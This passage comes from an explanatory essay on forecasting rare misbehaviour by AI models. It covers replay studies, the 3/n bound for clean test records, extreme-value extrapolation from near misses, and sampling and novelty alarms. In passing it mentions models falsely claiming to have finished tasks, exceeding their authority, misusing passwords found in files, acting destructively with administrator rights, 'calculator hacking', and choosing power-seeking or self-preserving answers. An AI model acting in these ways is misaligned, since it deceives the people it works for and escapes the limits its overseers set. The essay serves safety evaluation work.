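Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought, so the researchers also graded the replies without it. The average error for misalignment (here, mostly dishonest conduct) rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty increased most, becoming about three times as large, as one might expect of a failure that depends on reasoning that the reply doesn't show.

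The overall ranking of models also held up on very different inputs. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents long conversations to provoke serious misconduct. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. The researchers don't know whether this is because everyday prompts reveal a tendency that extends to high-stakes situations or because Petri's totals largely reflect everyday failures. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is weak evidence about rare, serious failures. Both measures also show a similar trend over time, so release dates alone may account for some of the agreement.

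In six categories connected with agentic work, such as false claims to have finished a task, forecast errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This can't be typical of the six, because they make up most of the eight misalignment categories, whose average error was only a factor of 3.6. A few very large errors probably account for most of the difference. It isn't surprising that the WildChat forecasts were poor here, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3 percent were only a greeting. The real rates also came from ChatGPT, where agentic work is less common than in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, so forecasts for Codex could be even worse.

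### Why long agent runs have few close analogs

More recent conversations would help, but an agent's behavior is also hard to predict from its opening prompt. Its behavior at step 80 depends on the files it has opened, the errors it has met and how it responded to them, and the prompt contains almost none of this. Two runs that both start with "Fix the failing test" can involve entirely different files, errors and fixes.

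Runs also drift apart when they start from the same place. Suppose that at each step a new run has a 95 percent chance of doing what an archived run did, provided that the two have matched so far. The chance that they still match after T steps is 0.95^T, which is 36 percent after 20 steps and 0.6 percent after 100. To be 95 percent sure of finding at least one archived run that matches all the way, the forecaster needs about

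3 / 0.95^T

runs of that same task. That comes to about 500 for 100 steps and 14 million for 300. This is the arithmetic behind van den Dool's 10^30 years of weather, with steps in place of dimensions. It overstates the problem, because many differences between runs, such as the name of a variable, don't matter. Nobody has a general way to tell which ones do.

*ARC-AGI-3* checks whether two games are really different by looking for a single program that solves both. If that program is at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined, the paper treats the games as probably too alike. This compares tasks by what a solver has to do, which is closer to what a forecaster of agents needs than a comparison of wording. But it requires a solution to both tasks, and a forecaster usually wants a prediction before anyone has solved them.

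Van den Dool got better analogs by matching a smaller region, and a forecaster can similarly match a single moment in a run. An archive may hold no run like the new one but hundreds of moments at which an agent lacked permission for something and found a password in a nearby file. If the agent misuses the password on a fraction h of such occasions, and a project involves m of them, the chance of at least one misuse is

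1 − (1 − h)^m

If h is 0.1 percent and m is 200, this is 18 percent. The forecaster then has to predict how often such moments will arise, which may be easier than predicting a whole run.

The earlier part of a run sometimes affects what a model does next, but matching a single moment to similar past moments assumes that it doesn't matter much. For example, a user may have said at step 3 not to use passwords. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the puzzle games nearly tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and a summary of its history, so two agents facing the same grid can act quite differently depending on what they remember.

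### How much a clean record proves

GPT-6 Astra scored 0 percent in OpenAI's test of exceeding authority. How high could the true rate be when nobody has seen a failure?

If failures occur independently at rate r, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − r)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would have produced a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate left satisfies

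(1 − r)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = −3.00. For small r, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, and so

r ≈ 3 / n

| Trials without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |

The first two rows, which are the ones that apply to nearest neighbors, use the exact equation because the shortcut is inaccurate for small n. If the model answered all five of the most similar prompts, its chance of refusing the new one could still be 45 percent, even if all six prompts had the same refusal rate. If OpenAI had run its test 100 times (a number chosen for illustration) with a result of zero, the true rate could still be 3 percent.

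Even if a replay the size of the WildChat study finds no failures of some kind, there could still be up to about 30,000 of them in a billion replies. This upper limit is too low if the trials aren't independent or the grader misses failures. If a thousand prompts are a hundred prompts in ten wordings each, the limit could be as high as 3 percent instead of 0.3 percent. A grader that catches only half the failures doubles the limit.

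### Forecasting failures from near misses

The 3/n rule counts every trial without a failure equally, even though a prompt that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the model misbehave is more worrying than one that had a one-in-a-billion chance. Developers can measure this difference. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such near misses to forecast failures that didn't occur in testing.

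For each test prompt, researchers estimate p, the chance that the model's reply shows the behavior. If the behavior is one exact reply, they can calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, without generating any replies. Let Q(n) be the value of p that only one prompt in n exceeds. A test of 1,000 prompts gives a rough estimate of Q(1,000), and the researchers try to predict Q(1,000,000) from the same results.

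They turn each p into a score that rises with it,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and write S(ψ) for the share of prompts that score above ψ. They assume that among the highest scores the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Because one prompt in n exceeds Q(n), they can set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

ψ = −(ln n + b) / a, and then Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ))

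(The paper prints a minus sign before b in this step, which doesn't follow from the previous line.)

The result is simpler than it looks. If p is written as 10^−x, each tenfold increase in n divides x by the same factor. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and that one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. Then x has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and the forecast continues the pattern:

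| One prompt in | x | Chance of the behavior on that prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 6.5% |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel.

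Their main test concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, another model wrote 100,000 requests. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The Claude models they tested are long out of date. The baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

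Of the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72 percent over all sample sizes. The average error over all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for the baseline. Since 72 percent of the forecasts were off by less than one order, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of 3,000 or more. The new method underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake, 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline.

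A more realistic version counted any reply that contained a key piece of the instructions. The researchers had to run each prompt at least 100 times, so they used only 10,000 prompts and one small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. When no prompt in the test sample had made such an answer more likely than not, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the baseline.

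A developer may also want to know the chance of at least one failure over a whole deployment, which is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure across many prompts can be high even when the chance for each prompt is tiny. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one is 63 percent. Forecasts of this overall chance from 1,000 requests were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

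All of this depends on the test prompts coming from the same source as the later ones. Jones and colleagues did not test a change of source, and they note that attackers adapt and users find new applications. They extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while popular models receive billions of prompts. The fit uses only the ten highest-scoring prompts, so a different test sample can change the forecast considerably. If a few prompts are dangerous for a reason that none of the test prompts shares, those ten scores provide no evidence of them.

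### Behavior that no past case shows

The extrapolation also requires someone to name the behavior in advance, since p is the probability of a specific behavior. Nearest-neighbor prediction has a stricter form of this limitation, because if every recorded outcome is zero, the forecast is zero whatever the weights, the embedding or the choice of k. The forecast for calculator hacking would have been zero before GPT-5.1.

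Defenders of analog forecasting can reply that a better archive reduces the problem, and for some failures this is right. They could begin by sampling unevenly. Suppose that 1 percent of prompts give an agent administrator rights, that the model does something destructive on 2 percent of those, and that it never does so elsewhere. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has only an 18 percent chance of containing a failure. If the forecaster instead takes 500 prompts from the small group and 500 from the rest, a failure is practically certain to turn up. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. To recover the overall rate, the forecaster weights each group by its true share:

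overall rate = 0.01 × rate with administrator rights + 0.99 × rate without

This method leaves more uncertainty about everything else. If five hundred prompts from the large group produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate there is 0.6 percent, twice the limit from a thousand. The method helps only if the forecaster has guessed correctly where failures are likely, so it works better for dangers the forecaster already suspects.

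An alarm for prompts with few close neighbors in the archive covers some of the remaining cases. The forecaster counts the archived prompts within a fixed distance of the new one and applies the rule for clean records to that count. With 1,000 close neighbors and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3 percent. With five neighbors and no failures, it is 45 percent. With no neighbors, the archive provides no evidence about the failure rate, so the system can pass the prompt to a person or run the model where it can do no damage. But if the alarm goes off for 1 percent of ten million daily prompts, somebody has to deal with 100,000 prompts a day.

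Some alarms will be false, because an input can be far from everything in the archive and yet familiar to the model from its training. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from an older test in the same series. Gemini 3 correctly used that test's code for colors in its reasoning, though the prompt included neither the code nor the test's name.

Missed failures are a bigger problem. When a new model starts to misbehave on ordinary prompts, as GPT-5.1 did with its calculator trick, every prompt closely resembles many past ones, so the alarm doesn't go off. Finding such failures takes a replay with an open-ended audit, as in Deployment Simulation.
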